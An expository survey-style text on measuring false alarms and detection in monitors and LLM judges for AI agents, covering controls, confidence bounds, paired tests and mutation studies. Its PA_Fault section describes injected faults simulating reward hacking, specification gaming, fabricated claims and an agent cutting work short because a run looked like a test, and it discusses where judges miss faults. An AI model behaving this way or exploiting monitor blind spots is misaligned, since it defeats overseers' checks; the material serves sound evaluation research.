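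Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, show how large the difference can be. They had AI agents write programs for tasks such as playing arcade games and managing a simulated web service. They then froze each program and changed its environment. A program had failed if it kept less than half of its original score, which a separate evaluator measured. One detector, the general monitor, learned the usual ranges of many recorded quantities from 20 normal runs and raised an alarm when a run left those ranges. Another, the outcome rule, raised an alarm when the program's success count fell below half its usual average. In two games and the web service, the results for programs written by OpenAI's Codex were:

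| | Failures caught | Alarms on unchanged runs | Alarms where the environment changed but the program still worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General monitor | 82–100% | at most 3% | 52–69% |
| Outcome rule | 91–93% | at most 5% | at most 11% |

When the unchanged runs are the only control, the general monitor looks about as good as the outcome rule. Adding the harmless changes shows that it mostly detects change, whether or not anything has failed. Cao and colleagues consider this acceptable only where responding to an alarm takes little effort. They count a program that lost 40% of its score as still working, so some alarms in the last column may reflect real but smaller losses. They report that the results change little if the limit for failure is 30% or 70% instead of half.

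A well-matched control can also mislead. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's caveats, points out that biases in opposite directions can cancel and give a reassuring result. For example, an injecting tool might drop comments, which makes a judge more likely to flag the code, and tidy the layout, which makes it less likely to. The flag rate would stay the same even though both edits affect the judge. Testing each edit separately would reveal their effects.

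Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result. For example, a tester could state that the judge passes if its flag rate on neutral changes is within two percentage points of its rate on the originals. The tester can also subtract a control's flag rate from the defect arm's rate, but this removes the effect of the tool's traces only if the control shares them.

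### Checking that a change is neutral

Whether a change is neutral depends on the definition of failure. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for programs that repair code, includes eight behaviour-preserving edits, one of which inserts a line that prints "log". This edit counts as neutral because the benchmark's tests check the value a function returns and ignore what it prints. For a monitor that reads the printed output, the same edit could be a real fault. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) gives the example of renaming a loop counter from "count" to "sum". The program still works, but a reviewer who also checks readability would be right to object.

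**Proof** is the strongest way to establish neutrality, and one proof can cover every use of a rule. For example, `i++` and `++i` both add one to `i` and differ only in the value they return, which a loop header discards. In C++, this proof holds only if `i` is an ordinary number, because a programmer can give the two operators different meanings for other types. Rewriting `x < 10` as "not `x >= 10`" is safe for whole numbers, but a decimal variable can hold the special value "not a number". Both comparisons are then false, so the original condition is false and the rewritten one is true. Renaming a variable is safe if the new name isn't already in use and every occurrence changes. *HEJ-Robust* ensures this with a program that parses the code.

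**Tests** cover only some inputs, so they can reveal that a change alters a program's behavior but can't prove that the change is neutral. The faulty even-number check described earlier, for example, would pass as a neutral change if the test suite had no negative odd numbers. Tests are most useful for catching mistakes in the editing tool, such as a renaming that missed one occurrence. They aren't always available, though. Amin and colleagues couldn't run the contest's hidden tests on their edited programs, so they relied on the design of their edits.

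Human review is often the only way to check cases made of ordinary text. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) used a language model to alter programming tasks, such as by adding typing errors or making the vocabulary less precise. A different model checked whether each edit had changed only what it was supposed to change. Three researchers then reviewed a sample of 100 and agreed with the model 97% of the time. Agreement was lower, at 86%, on whether the edited text looked natural. Naturalness matters because unnatural text is a trace of the tool that may give an edit away.

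A language model's approval is weaker evidence for code. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) examined cases where models misjudged whether a mutant was equivalent to its original. In 37 cases, the model misunderstood a rule of the C language, mainly how `++` and `--` change a variable. In 19 others, it failed to see that two calculations always give the same result. The neutral change from `i++` to `++i` depends on the kind of rule that the models got wrong most often in C. Wrongly rejecting a neutral change only loses the tester a control, but wrongly approving a harmful one puts a defect in the clean arm.

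### Clean cases that contain defects

Even an untouched original can contain a real defect. If the detector finds it, the tester scores a correct flag as a false alarm. The defect may have been unknown, as with the textbook program that failed on mixed line endings, or someone may have recorded the wrong label. Amin and colleagues found wrong labels in their own data. An earlier version of their analysis listed 193 programs as accepted, but the contest had rejected 35 of them, all submitted for the same contest problem. The team corrected the list before choosing programs for the controls. If they had used the whole uncorrected list, a perfect judge would have flagged those 35 and appeared to have a false-alarm rate of 18%.

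If a share h of the supposedly clean cases contains defects, the identity for the reported rate applies to the clean arm as well:

measured false-alarm rate = false-alarm rate × (1 − h) + detection rate × h

Suppose two detectors both have a true false-alarm rate of 1%, and 2% of the supposedly clean cases contain defects. A detector that catches 90% of failures will have a measured false-alarm rate of 2.8%, and one that catches 20% will have a measured rate of 1.4%. Hidden defects therefore raise the better detector's measured rate more. A tester also can't show a rate below 1% for an excellent detector when 2% of the cases are defective.

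The usual remedy is to have a person read every clean case that the detector flagged and remove those that turn out to be defective. The detector normally flags few clean cases, so this takes much less work than checking all the clean cases. But a reviewer who sees only flagged cases knows that the detector flagged them and may be too willing to agree. Mixing in some unflagged cases, without saying which are which, reduces this problem. Defective cases that the detector didn't flag will remain in the denominator, but a small number of them has little effect on the false alarm rate.

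*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that judges sometimes reject correct code for reasons unrelated to correctness. If the judge's task is to find incorrect behaviour, these rejections are false alarms, even if the reviewer agrees with the criticism.

### How many clean cases a claim needs

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, describe a program that checks whether the saved records of an AI-agent experiment support its reported results. It gave the expected verdict on all 11 faults they planted and raised no false alarm on eight benign variations:

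- a different order of fields in a data file
- different spacing
- a different way of writing the same whole number
- a different encoding of the same text characters
- a different order of items in a set
- a second delivery of the same record
- different timestamps that concern only the transport of the record
- a valid retry, with the record of it kept

The valid retry is the only control that closely resembles a fault. Zhu and Chang paired it with a planted fault called "retry shadowing", which the program detected. Most of the other controls vary the format of the records, and the program standardizes records and removes duplicates before checking them. Passing those controls shows that this preparation works, but gives little evidence of how the program would treat an unusual but valid experiment. Zhu and Chang describe the results as a check, on a small set of cases, that the program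 conforms to its specification.

Eight cases would be too few even if they were a random sample of valid records. If the false-alarm rate is f, the probability of seeing no false alarms in n independent clean cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, eight cases would all pass 17% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

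upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector raises no false alarms on eight clean cases, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 31%, so a detector that raises a false alarm on three valid records in ten could plausibly have produced the same result. For larger samples of n cases, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and limits it to samples of more than 30. In the ARGUS test, neither monitor flagged any of the 80 clean rows, which gives an upper bound of 3.7%. Claiming a rate below 1% takes 299 clean cases with no false alarms.

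When the detector raises some false alarms, a tester can use the Clopper–Pearson interval for the false-alarm rate. It is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a bell-curve approximation, which works badly for rates near zero. If the detector flags x of n clean cases, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which x or fewer flags would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would have a probability of 2.5%. If x is zero, the lower limit is zero. The interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, often more, so it tends to be somewhat wide.

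In Amin and colleagues' test, Claude reacted to one of 129 neutral changes and DeepSeek to 27 of 180. The method gives an interval of 0.02% to 4.2% for Claude's rate and 10% to 21% for DeepSeek's. The two judges clearly differ, but Claude's result doesn't establish that its rate is below 1%.

The 3/n rule puts the whole 5% on one side, which suits a claim that the rate is below some limit. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval leaves only 2.5% on that side, so its upper limit is higher: 37% for eight clean cases with no flags, and 1.2% for 300. With the one-sided version, a claim of less than 1% needs this many clean cases:

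| False alarms found | Clean cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The tester should choose a row before starting. A tester who plans for 299 cases, finds one false alarm and then extends the test to 473 has had two chances to pass, so the 5% error rate no longer holds.

These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Thirty neutral changes to each of ten programs make 300 cases, but a judge that misreads one program may flag all thirty of its versions. Amin and colleagues therefore calculated the intervals for their main results by resampling whole programs instead of individual edits. The intervals above for Claude and DeepSeek do not account for this and are probably too narrow, since many programs contributed two edits. For a claim about a rate below 1%, 300 different programs with one edit each are much better evidence than ten programs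 with thirty edits each.

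## Comparing each injected defect with its own clean original

A detection rate and a false-alarm rate can mislead if they come from different mixes of cases. Suppose a judge reviewing a customer-support agent flags half of all runs that end in a refund and none of the others, whether or not anything went wrong. A tester injects 100 faults, 80 of them into refund runs because most of the faults involve money. The tester also has 100 clean controls, of which 50 are refund runs. The judge has no ability to detect faults, but it seems to have a modest one because it flags 40% of the faults and only 25% of the controls.

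The tester avoids this mistake by comparing each faulty run with its clean parent, the original run without the fault. The judge flags 40 of the 80 faulty refund runs, but it also flags the clean parents of those 40.

### The paired difference and Youden's J

The paired difference is the share of injected defects that the detector flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags. A tester can also calculate it by counting pairs:

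paired difference = (pairs with a flag on the defect only − pairs with a flag on the parent only) ÷ all pairs

Pairs in which both versions get the same verdict cancel out.

Youden's J, like the paired difference, is a detection rate minus a false-alarm rate. The two are equal if the clean arm consists of the parents, each counted once for every defect made from it. With any other clean arm they can differ, as in the example above, where J is 0.15 and the paired difference is zero.

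*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using J to choose a judge for comparing systems. If a judge's error rates are the same on every system, a higher J preserves more of the real gap between the systems' failure rates. J also doesn't depend on the share of failures in the test set, unlike ordinary accuracy. For example, if 5% of cases are failures, a judge that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. The paper suggests reporting J as balanced accuracy, (J + 1) ÷ 2, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean cases that the judge passes. A useless judge scores 0.5 on this scale and a perfect one scores 1.

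Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Some cases are so confusing that a judge flags them with or without a defect, and in others it passes both versions. If the two arms contain unrelated cases, one arm may get more of the confusing ones by luck. With pairs, every case appears on both sides. Here are the results of an invented test with 100 pairs:

| | Parent flagged | Parent passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
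| Defect flagged | 38 | 22 |
| Defect passed | 2 | 38 |

The judge flags 60 defects and 40 parents, a difference of 20 points. The standard error of a paired difference is

√((share of pairs with different verdicts − difference²) ÷ number of pairs)

which here is √((0.24 − 0.04) ÷ 100), or about 4.5 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 11 to 29 points. If the same 60% and 40% came from two sets of unrelated cases, the interval would run from 6 to 34, and the tester would need 240 cases in each arm to match the precision of 100 pairs.

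Even when each defective case is compared with its untouched original, the detector may be reacting to traces of the edit, so the tester still needs controls with a harmless edit. The paired difference is also zero whenever the detector flags both versions, so a detector that flags 30% of the originals can score at most 0.7, even if it notices every defect.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is used to check whether a paired difference could be due to chance. It uses only the pairs in which the two versions got different verdicts. If the defects made no difference, the flag in each of those pairs would be equally likely to fall on the defect or the parent. In the table above, 24 pairs have different verdicts, and they split 22 to 2. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 28,000 sets of 24 such pairs, so it is a poor explanation.

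This calculation is the exact version of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too cautious. With a 5% threshold, its false alarm rate when there is no real difference should be about 5%, but it was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. In one of their examples, doctors tested 21 children for a lung problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had the problem only afterwards and one only before. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039, so only the mid-p result is significant at the 5% level. The mid-p test's false alarm rate isn't guaranteed to stay below 5%, but it did in all 9,595 scenarios they tried.

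A small p-value doesn't mean the detector is good. A split of 22 to 2 gives the same p-value in 100 pairs as in 10,000, but the paired difference is 20 percentage points with 100 pairs and 0.2 with 10,000. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which isn't true if many defects share one parent.

### A support desk with six known faults

Some faults never reach a judge's input, and for those the correct paired difference is zero. Mohammadi (2026) built a test around this fact in *trajectory-judge*. In a simulated support desk for an online shop, an agent handles refund requests with seven tools. Under a written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate if no refund is due, and reply to the customer. The agent is a fixed script that always follows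 the procedure. The payment tool will refund an order even if the agent never checked its eligibility, as a real payment service would.

Each injected fault changes one step of a scripted run. A program then replays the edited list of tool calls in a fresh copy of the shop, so the logged results are what the simulation returns for those calls. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types. Mohammadi labelled every fault by whether it changes the reply and whether the case still ends in the right refund or escalation. Faults that leave the outcome right are called silent, and the rest are called loud.

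Two of the judges ran on the same language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters (14B). The reply-only judge read the request and the final reply. The step judge read the whole run and had instructions to check each step.

| Fault | What the agent does | Changes the reply? | Flagged by reply-only judge | Its paired difference | Flagged by step judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong tool | looks up the order twice and never reads the policy | no | 34% | 0 | 100% |
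| Invented argument | asks for the policy of a made-up product | no | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Skipped check | refunds without checking eligibility | no | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Ignored result | refunds more than the authorised amount | no | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Early stop | sends a holding message and stops | yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% |
| Invented promise | adds an unsupported sentence to the reply | yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% |
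| None (clean runs) | follows the procedure | | 33% | | 0% |

### The judge that could not see the fault

For the first four types, the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty run as for its clean parent. It gave matching verdicts in all 151 pairs where it judged both runs. Yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, so a reader who saw only the detection rates would think it was fairly good at catching skipped checks.

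The detector's flag rates depended on the type of request. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of 16 requests for orders already refunded, and none of the other 50. The injector could place skipped checks and ignored results only where a refund was due, so runs with those two defects had the high flag rates. The injector placed the other two defects across all types of request.

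Subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate would not have corrected this. The judge flagged 109 of the 200 invisible faults (54.5%) and 33% of the clean runs, so the unpaired difference is still 21.5 points, even though the judge had no means of detecting these faults.

Splitting the faults by outcome doesn't help much either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones, but the paired differences are only 0.39 and 0.05. More than half of the loud faults it flagged left no trace in the reply. Its real ability to detect faults came entirely from the two types that change the reply.

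The detection rate was also unstable. Mohammadi later reran the judge with the same model and evidence on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Its detection rates on the four invisible types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, but the paired difference was zero in both runs.

A paired difference gives no credit for flagging a defect when the judge also flags its clean parent. The judge flagged all 50 early stops but also 17 of their parents, so its score is 0.66. On the invented promises, it flagged only the faulty version in 10 pairs and only the parent in 2. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.039, and the mid-p version gives 0.022. Both suggest a real but small effect.

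### Judges that saw every step

The step judge flagged all 200 faults that were invisible in the reply and none of the 100 clean runs. It caught 77% of the silent faults overall, including 100% of three types but only 18% of the invented promises.

The injector chose each promise from four fixed sentences, and the 18% detection rate depends heavily on one of them. The judge caught the sentence offering a €10 voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 faults. A keyword search of the judge's written reasoning found that in at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented content and accepted it. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.004 for this type of fault, but it assumes the 50 faults are independent, and they contain only four different sentences. The detection rate could be much higher or lower with other sentences.

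Zero false alarms in 100 clean runs also leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain, with an upper 95% limit of 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of real traffic were faulty, every flag would be correct at the observed rates, but only 55% would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. A tester would need about 735 clean runs without a flag to guarantee 90% by the same method, treating the detection rate as exact.

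Another judge had the same instructions and saw the same steps but ran on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (8B). It flagged 297 of the 300 faults (a detection rate of 99%) and all 100 clean runs, so its paired difference was −0.01. Its F1 score, a common summary that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.85. A judge that flagged everything would have scored 0.86, because three-quarters of the test set was faulty. The 8B judge named the correct faulty step in 222 of its 297 detections, so its output was useful for locating faults even though its flags did not help distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

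Mohammadi also tried a majority vote over three verdicts from the 14B model. This tripled the compute without a measurable gain, mainly because the votes tended to miss the same faults. Of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed, 32 got no votes.

The step judge had both more evidence and different instructions, so the comparison with the reply-only judge doesn't show which one made the difference. In October 2026, Mohammadi ran the 14B model with every combination of the two, after publishing predictions, and judged the missing parents so that every fault had a pair. On the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged, the paired differences were:

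| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw the reply only | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Saw every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

The evidence was necessary, and the instructions then accounted for the last 0.31. A judge that saw every step but was instructed to judge the reply still caught all the skipped checks and ignored results, but it missed most of the wrong tools and about a third of the invented arguments. No combination of evidence and instructions detected invented promises well, and the best score was 0.26.

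### A rule that fitted the script too closely

Mohammadi also tested an ordinary program that checks each run against eight rules. It caught every fault of four types but none of the wrong tools or invented promises, because no rule covered those two types. After seeing these results, Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that requires the tool calls to follow the script's exact order. The new rule caught all 50 wrong-tool faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs.

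The ninth rule did much worse on runs by a real agent. Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 requests, and 47 of the runs passed both the original eight rules and a check of the outcome. The ninth rule flagged 27 of those 47. The agent had escalated more than once in 25 of the flagged runs and had escalated without checking eligibility in 17. The written procedure requires that check only before a refund, so escalating without it may be acceptable. Some of the 27 could still contain real faults, since the original rules can't detect every type, but a repeated escalation is very different from the fault the ninth rule was meant to catch.

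The clean runs could not have exposed this problem. All 100 came from the same script, so they tested a rule about the order of calls on nearly the same case 100 times. Pairing doesn't help, because the clean originals came from that script too. It removes differences between the two arms, but both can still lack the variety of real work.

The step judge also scored lower on the real agent's early stops than on injected ones. In the October rerun, it caught 44 of the 50 injected early stops, but only 6 of the 13 by the real agent that the rules or the outcome check had marked as failures. The seven it passed ended with an answer that read like a resolution, which the injector never produces.

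### PA_Fault and its 637 pairs

A larger paired test comes from the AI data company Scale AI. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test suite called PA_Fault and a verifier called SAURON. A verifier judges whether a run meets a written criterion, such as "the agent checked the account before reporting the total". SAURON searches the log of the agent's actions and the final state of its environment, such as saved files, one small piece at a time. For each claim SAURON makes, a separate check retrieves the cited source and tests whether it supports the claim. SAURON can use only claims that pass this check in its verdict.

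PA_Fault has 49 pairs in each of 13 families, 637 in total. They come from recorded runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a personal assistant in a simulated environment. Several families simulate reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. Sanayei and colleagues wrote these scenarios themselves, so they aren't exploits that a model discovered in training. Seven of the families are:

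| Family | Faulty version | Control | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped call | removes a successful tool call | keeps it | The call succeeded |
| Fabricated claim | adds a claim of something the agent never did | adds a claim that the log supports | The agent did what it claims |
| Specification gaming | removes the action but keeps its result | keeps both | The action appears in the log |
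| Evaluation awareness | adds a remark about cutting work short because the run looked like a test | has no such remark | The agent took no such shortcut |
| State mismatch | changes a stored value but not the reported one | changes neither | The two values agree |
| Silent write failure | deletes a value that a tool reported saving | keeps it | The value is in the final state |
| Blameless failure | replaces a successful result with a service error | keeps the success | The agent attempted the action |

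In the fabricated-claim family, both the defective version and the control get an extra sentence, so a verifier can't score well by reacting to added text. Most other families pair an edited run with an unedited one.

Sanayei and colleagues screened the source runs to make sure the intended verdicts were correct. If they planned to delete a tool call, no other successful call could have the same name and arguments, because the duplicate would still satisfy the criterion. They also searched the original call's result for signs of failure, even if the call was marked successful. A value chosen for a state mismatch had to appear exactly once in the original state, and its replacement could not appear there at all. They searched controls for remarks about being tested and for hidden instructions. They left out unclear runs, which makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the cases easier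 than ordinary ones.

All the verifiers in the main comparison ran on GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Verifier | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Paired difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAURON | 97% | 2% | +0.95 |
| Autorubric, with the full log | 84% | 13% | +0.71 |
| Gandalf, with the full log | 74% | 7% | +0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | +0.36 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | +0.09 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | +0.08 |
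| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

In their default forms, Autorubric, Gandalf and Archipelago don't read the log, where many of the faults are. Their low scores are therefore partly due to missing evidence, as with Mohammadi's reply-only judge. Giving Autorubric and Gandalf the log raised their scores by 0.88 and 0.58, but both still scored well below SAURON.

In this table, "detection" means a correct verdict on the faulty version, and "false alarm" means a wrong verdict on the control. In 12 families the two versions have opposite correct verdicts, so a verifier that always gives the same answer scores zero. In the blameless-failure family, the criterion holds in both versions, so a verifier that always answers "met" scores 1. Always answering "met" therefore averages 0.08 over the 13 families, the same as Archipelago. Archipelago didn't always give the same answer, since it scored 1.00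 on silent write failures and 0.55 on state mismatches, so it must have averaged slightly below zero on the other 11 families.

### What a negative difference can mean

On state mismatches, Gandalf with the full log scored −0.27 and Autorubric with the full log scored −0.94, while SAURON scored 0.90. On silent write failures, Gandalf and Autorubric scored −0.10 and −0.20, while SAURON scored 1.00. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* describes a test with a negative J as misleading because its results go against the true diagnosis. Collot and colleagues point out that reversing the verdicts would correct such a test. Sanayei and colleagues take the negative scores to mean that the verifiers flagged controls more often than faults.

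That reading doesn't fit Autorubric's −0.94 well. Autorubric can't inspect the final state, and a state mismatch changes only the state. It should therefore be unable to distinguish the two versions and should score near zero. The scoring rule is a more likely explanation. Sanayei and colleagues count an abstention or a missing verdict as an error on both versions, which lowers the detection rate and raises the false-alarm rate. A verifier that always replied "cannot tell" would score −1 without giving any verdicts to reverse. Gandalf can read the state, so this explanation fits its negative scores less well. Counting abstentions separately would show whether the explanation is correct.

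### A system tested by its own developers

Sanayei and colleagues developed SAURON, designed the faults and configured the competing verifiers. As precautions, they developed SAURON on separate runs, fixed its prompts and settings before the test, and used the released versions of the other verifiers. They also reported a family of faults on which SAURON lost. When the injection moved a tool call to after the final reply, SAURON scored 0.69 and Autorubric with the log scored 1.00.

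Still, some of the faults closely match SAURON's design. It is instructed to look for disagreements between the log and the final state, and some PA_Fault families are built on such disagreements. The other verifiers kept their standard instructions even when they received the log. In Mohammadi's experiment, changing the instructions alone moved the paired difference by 0.31 on some faults, more than SAURON's 0.24 lead over Autorubric with the log. SAURON may well be the best of these verifiers, but the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from checking claims against their sources and how much from better instructions. An independent team could find out by giving every verifier the same instructions. Sanayei and colleagues also tested SAURON on errors that real agents made, which avoids the problem of choosing one's own faults.

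### Equal differences, opposite uses

A paired difference or a J combines two kinds of error in one number, so very different detectors can have the same score. Suppose two detectors each check 10,000 runs, of which 500 are failures:

| | Detector C | Detector D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | 95% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 45% | 0% |
| J | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failures caught | 475 | 250 |
| False alarms | 4,275 | 0 |
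| Share of flags that are real | 10% | 100% |

Detector C could serve as a first screen if missing a failure is serious and a quick second check follows. It would be a poor choice for blocking runs automatically, because it would stop almost half of the clean ones. Detector D can block runs safely but misses half of the failures.

Choosing the detector with the higher J also means accepting how J weights the two kinds of error. In this example, one percentage point of the detection rate is 5 failures, and one point of the false alarm rate is 95 clean runs. J gives the two points equal weight, so one missed failure counts as much as 19 false alarms. William Youden, who proposed the index for medical tests in 1950, wrote that it treats the two errors as equally undesirable. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only when half of the cases are failures.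 In general, the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss is the share of clean cases divided by the share of failures. This number changes with the failure rate, even if the user's priorities stay the same.

In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, two judges assessed 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety policy. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, for a J of 0.61. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69, for a J of 0.49. Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want to compare models. But someone who has to review the flags would read 64 more false alarms with A than with B to find 16 more violations, or four for each extra violation. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a violation does and how long a review takes.

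Even for comparing systems, J doesn't account for random variation in the reported failure rates. If one system fails 5% of the time and another fails 10%, detectors C and D both report a gap of 2.5 points on average. But C reports rates of 47.5% and 50%, where random variation is much larger than at D's 2.5% and 5%. With 1,000 runs per system, the gap is about 1.1 standard errors for C and 2.9 for D, so D would usually show which system is worse, while C often would not.

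## Mutation tests of language-model judges

Researchers began testing language software with controlled changes to text a few years before they used language models as judges. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a fixed set of tests that alter a text. For each test, they specified in advance whether the program's output should change. In 2024, Doddapaneni and colleagues applied the idea to language-model judges with a benchmark called FBI. According to *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), FBI covers 22 categories of error in factuality, instruction-following, coherence and reasoning, and people checked all 2,400 altered answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges tested on FBI often failed to notice a drop in quality. Most later tests also give the judge correct cases, and the results on those are often more informative than the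 results on the flawed ones.

### Mutants and rewrites of accepted code

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* includes a test with both injected defects and clean controls. The researchers started with 332 correct functions, 236 in Java and 96 in Python, that OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both judged to do what a written description asked for. For the defects, they used a tool to mutate each function and picked one mutant at random. For the controls, they rewrote each function by hand without changing what it does, for instance by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop, swapping two independent statements or renaming a variable.

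| Judge and language | Mutants rejected | Correct rewrites rejected | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo, Java | at least 88% | 21% | at least 67 points |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python | 97% | 36% | 61 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Java | at least 88% | 46% | at least 42 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Python | at least 88% | 54% | at least 34 points |

On the mutants alone, both judges look excellent. But GPT-3.5-turbo also rejected more than half of the correct Python rewrites.

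The study can't separate reactions to the edit from random variation, because the researchers didn't have the judges assess the originals again. They relied on the earlier acceptances, some of which may have been due to chance. GPT-4-turbo had rejected 28% of all the correct Java functions. If each function had had the same 28% chance of rejection, a second run on the accepted ones would have rejected about 28% without any edit. The 21% in the table is lower than that. The 36% for Python is also lower than the 54% of correct Python functions that the judge had rejected overall. Real verdicts are more consistent than this extreme case, so the edits probably caused some of the rejections, but it is impossible to say how many without a second run on the 332 originals.

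The differences in the last column are more reliable because random variation affects mutants and rewrites alike, but they depend on the mutants being faulty. The researchers had test suites for these functions but don't report checking whether the mutants fail them. If 10% of the Python mutants were equivalent to their originals, GPT-4-turbo must have wrongly rejected at least 70% of those to reject 97% overall.

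GPT-4-turbo was much worse at catching natural mistakes than injected ones. It caught 50% of the functions that failed their tests in Java and 65% in Python. Subtracting its false-alarm rates on correct functions gives a Youden's J of only 0.22 for Java and 0.11 for Python. Unclear or incomplete tasks explain part of the gap. When the researchers read a sample of faulty functions that the judges had accepted, they attributed 27% of the errors to ambiguous descriptions and 32% to missing information about the surrounding code. The mutation test probably excluded many such cases because it used only functions that both judges had already accepted. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current judges.

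### Matching a complaint to a planted defect

*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that list problems instead of giving a yes or no. The judges review domain class diagrams, which software engineers use to plan a system. These diagrams show the system's main concepts, called classes, with their attributes and relationships. A library's diagram might have a Book class with a title attribute and a relationship to a Member class. Many different diagrams can suit the same written description, so it is easier to make a reasonable diagram worse in a known way than to define a single correct one for comparison.

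Delcourt and colleagues started with 50 diagrams, 45 from an expert-curated collection and five simpler ones of their own. They applied 11 mutation operators to produce 547 mutants. Six judges (three models with two prompts each) assessed every mutant once, giving 3,282 judgments.

A program decides whether a judge caught the defect. Each operator writes a short description of the change it made, such as "the class Library is missing". An embedding model converts this description and each of the judge's complaints into lists of numbers, which are similar for sentences with similar meanings. If any complaint has a similarity of at least 0.55 to the description, the mutant counts as killed.

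This program also makes mistakes. Delcourt and colleagues compared it with hand labels for 209 judgments. It found 95% of the real catches, and 86% of the catches it counted were real. So the true number of catches in that sample was about 0.86 ÷ 0.95, or 91%, of the number it counted. If the same proportion held throughout, the overall kill ratio of 82.4% would fall to about 75%. The correction may be too small, because the team chose the similarity threshold that worked best on those same 209 judgments. All 209 came from GPT-5 mini, and other models' complaints may use different wording.

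| Planted change | Kill ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Remove an attribute | 62% |
| Remove a class | 73% |
| Remove a relationship | 73% |
| Reverse a relationship | 76% |
| Add a plausible but unjustified class | 77% |
| Add a plausible but unjustified attribute | 77% |
| Add an irrelevant relationship | 78% |
| Add a technical class | 87% |
| Add a technical attribute | 93% |
| Add a class from an unrelated field | 96% |
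| Add an attribute from an unrelated field | 98% |

The judges caught 69% of removals on average and 86% of additions. A likely reason is that a judge can often spot a foreign element by reading the diagram alone, whereas it can only notice a missing one by checking the description. Delcourt and colleagues suggest treating the two easiest operators as a basic check, because including them in the total makes a judge look better at subtle defects than it is. (The 11 operators average 80.7% although they have almost equal numbers of mutants, so either these figures or the reported total must be slightly off.)

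### How long lists inflate a kill ratio

Delcourt and colleagues ran the six judges on ten unmutated diagrams to see how many complaints were justified. The 60 judgments contained 428 complaints, about seven each, and people trained in this kind of modelling decided which were valid.

| Model | Kill ratio on mutants | Valid complaints on unmutated diagrams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
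| GPT-5 mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.4% | 31.6% |

GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.3-Codex have almost the same kill ratio, but nearly two-thirds of GPT-5 mini's complaints were wrong, compared with about a third of GPT-5.3-Codex's.

One matching complaint is enough to kill a mutant, so each extra complaint gives the judge another chance. If a judge makes k complaints and each has a probability q of matching the planted defect by accident, the probability of an accidental kill is

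1 − (1 − q)^k

assuming that the matches are independent. With q at 5%, a judge that makes two complaints gets an accidental kill 10% of the time. With seven complaints the figure is 30%, and with 15 it is 54%.

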